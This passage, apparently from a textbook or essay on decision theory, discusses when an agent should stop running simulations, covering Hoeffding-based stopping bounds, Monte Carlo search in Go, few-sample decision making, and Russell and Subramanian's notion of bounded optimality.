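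An agent that considers only one run at a time may stop too early. In the choice between A and B, it would take eleven failures in a row to bring B's posterior mean below A's, so one more run of B has no value by itself, although a larger batch might have some. Even an agent that plans further ahead may have no fixed limit on the number of runs. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the candidate's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3 and the incumbent's is 1/2. If runs use few enough resources, the agent should continue whenever successes and failures are nearly equal, and they could stay nearly equal for any number of runs.

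Hoeffding's inequality can help an agent decide when to stop even if it has no prior. If the agent will choose the policy with the highest average, Hay and colleagues bound the value per run of testing the current leader further by

$$\frac{2\bar X_A}{n_B}\,e^{-1.37\,(\bar X_B - \bar X_A)^2\, n_B}.$$

Here B is the leader, $n_B$ is its number of runs, and $\bar X_A$ and $\bar X_B$ are the two averages. This limit is 0.0045 after B's 200 runs and would be about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ after 10,000 runs with the same averages.

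They used such bounds to choose which moves to simulate in the game of Go, and to stop when the bounds fell below a threshold. On a small board with 10,000 simulations per move, their program won 64% of games against one that used a search rule like Monte Carlo AIXI's. That rule comes from problems in which every trial is a real action, so it avoids options that look bad. In a simulator, testing a bad policy usually takes no more computation than testing a good one.

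When decisions are frequent, the best number of runs may be very small. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) study this as an explanation of human behaviour, and find that making many quick decisions from very few samples may be the best long-run strategy. For example, suppose the robot repeatedly chooses between two turns, one simulated run points to the correct turn 70% of the time, and making the turn takes as long as ten runs. In the time of 1,000 runs, the robot makes on average 50 correct turns by guessing, 64 with one run per decision, 60 with the majority of three runs, and 56 with the majority of five. One run per decision is best here, even though Hoeffding's margin for one run at $\delta = 0.01$ is 1.5, which is wider than the whole scale of utility.

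### Bounded optimality

Calculating the value of a computation also takes computation. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing computations is often harder than the original decision, so an agent that did it perfectly each time might never act. They are equally critical of programs that find the right answer too late, such as a chess program that takes $10^{50}$ times too long to pick the right move. AIXItl has a similar defect, because its optimality theorem leaves out the time spent searching for proofs.

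Their alternative is to judge the whole program. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine $M$ and a class of environments if it solves

$$\max_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M} V(p),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run, and $V(p)$ is the expected utility of running $p$ on $M$, including any losses from thinking too long. Russell and Subramanian construct such programs for a simple class of machines and illustrate them with an automated mail sorter.

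By this standard, a program that always makes 1,000 runs and picks the policy with the highest certificate could be the best one available, even though it sometimes acts on a bound that a Bayesian would know to be false. Any program that checked for such cases might lose more from the delay than it gained. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly argues that a habit requiring little effort can satisfy the principle of maximising expected utility, because the principle specifies which acts to choose but not how to find them.

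The best program may therefore use different methods for different decisions. It might make one run to choose a turn at a junction, but spend the time to obtain a certificate for a planner that will serve 100 towns. Which decisions warrant a certificate depends on the environments and the machine, and a designer can rarely calculate $V(p)$ for a whole program.

But the designer can estimate it by sampling. To compare a program that uses certificates with one that uses a flat prior, the designer simulates each complete program on random decision problems, deducts a penalty for thinking time, and computes a lower bound on the difference in expected utility. With 23,000 problems for each program, utilities between 0 and 1 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, Hoeffding's margin for this difference is about 0.024. If the flat-prior program's average utility is higher by more than that, the designer has a certificate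 that this program, which does not use certificates, has the higher expected utility.
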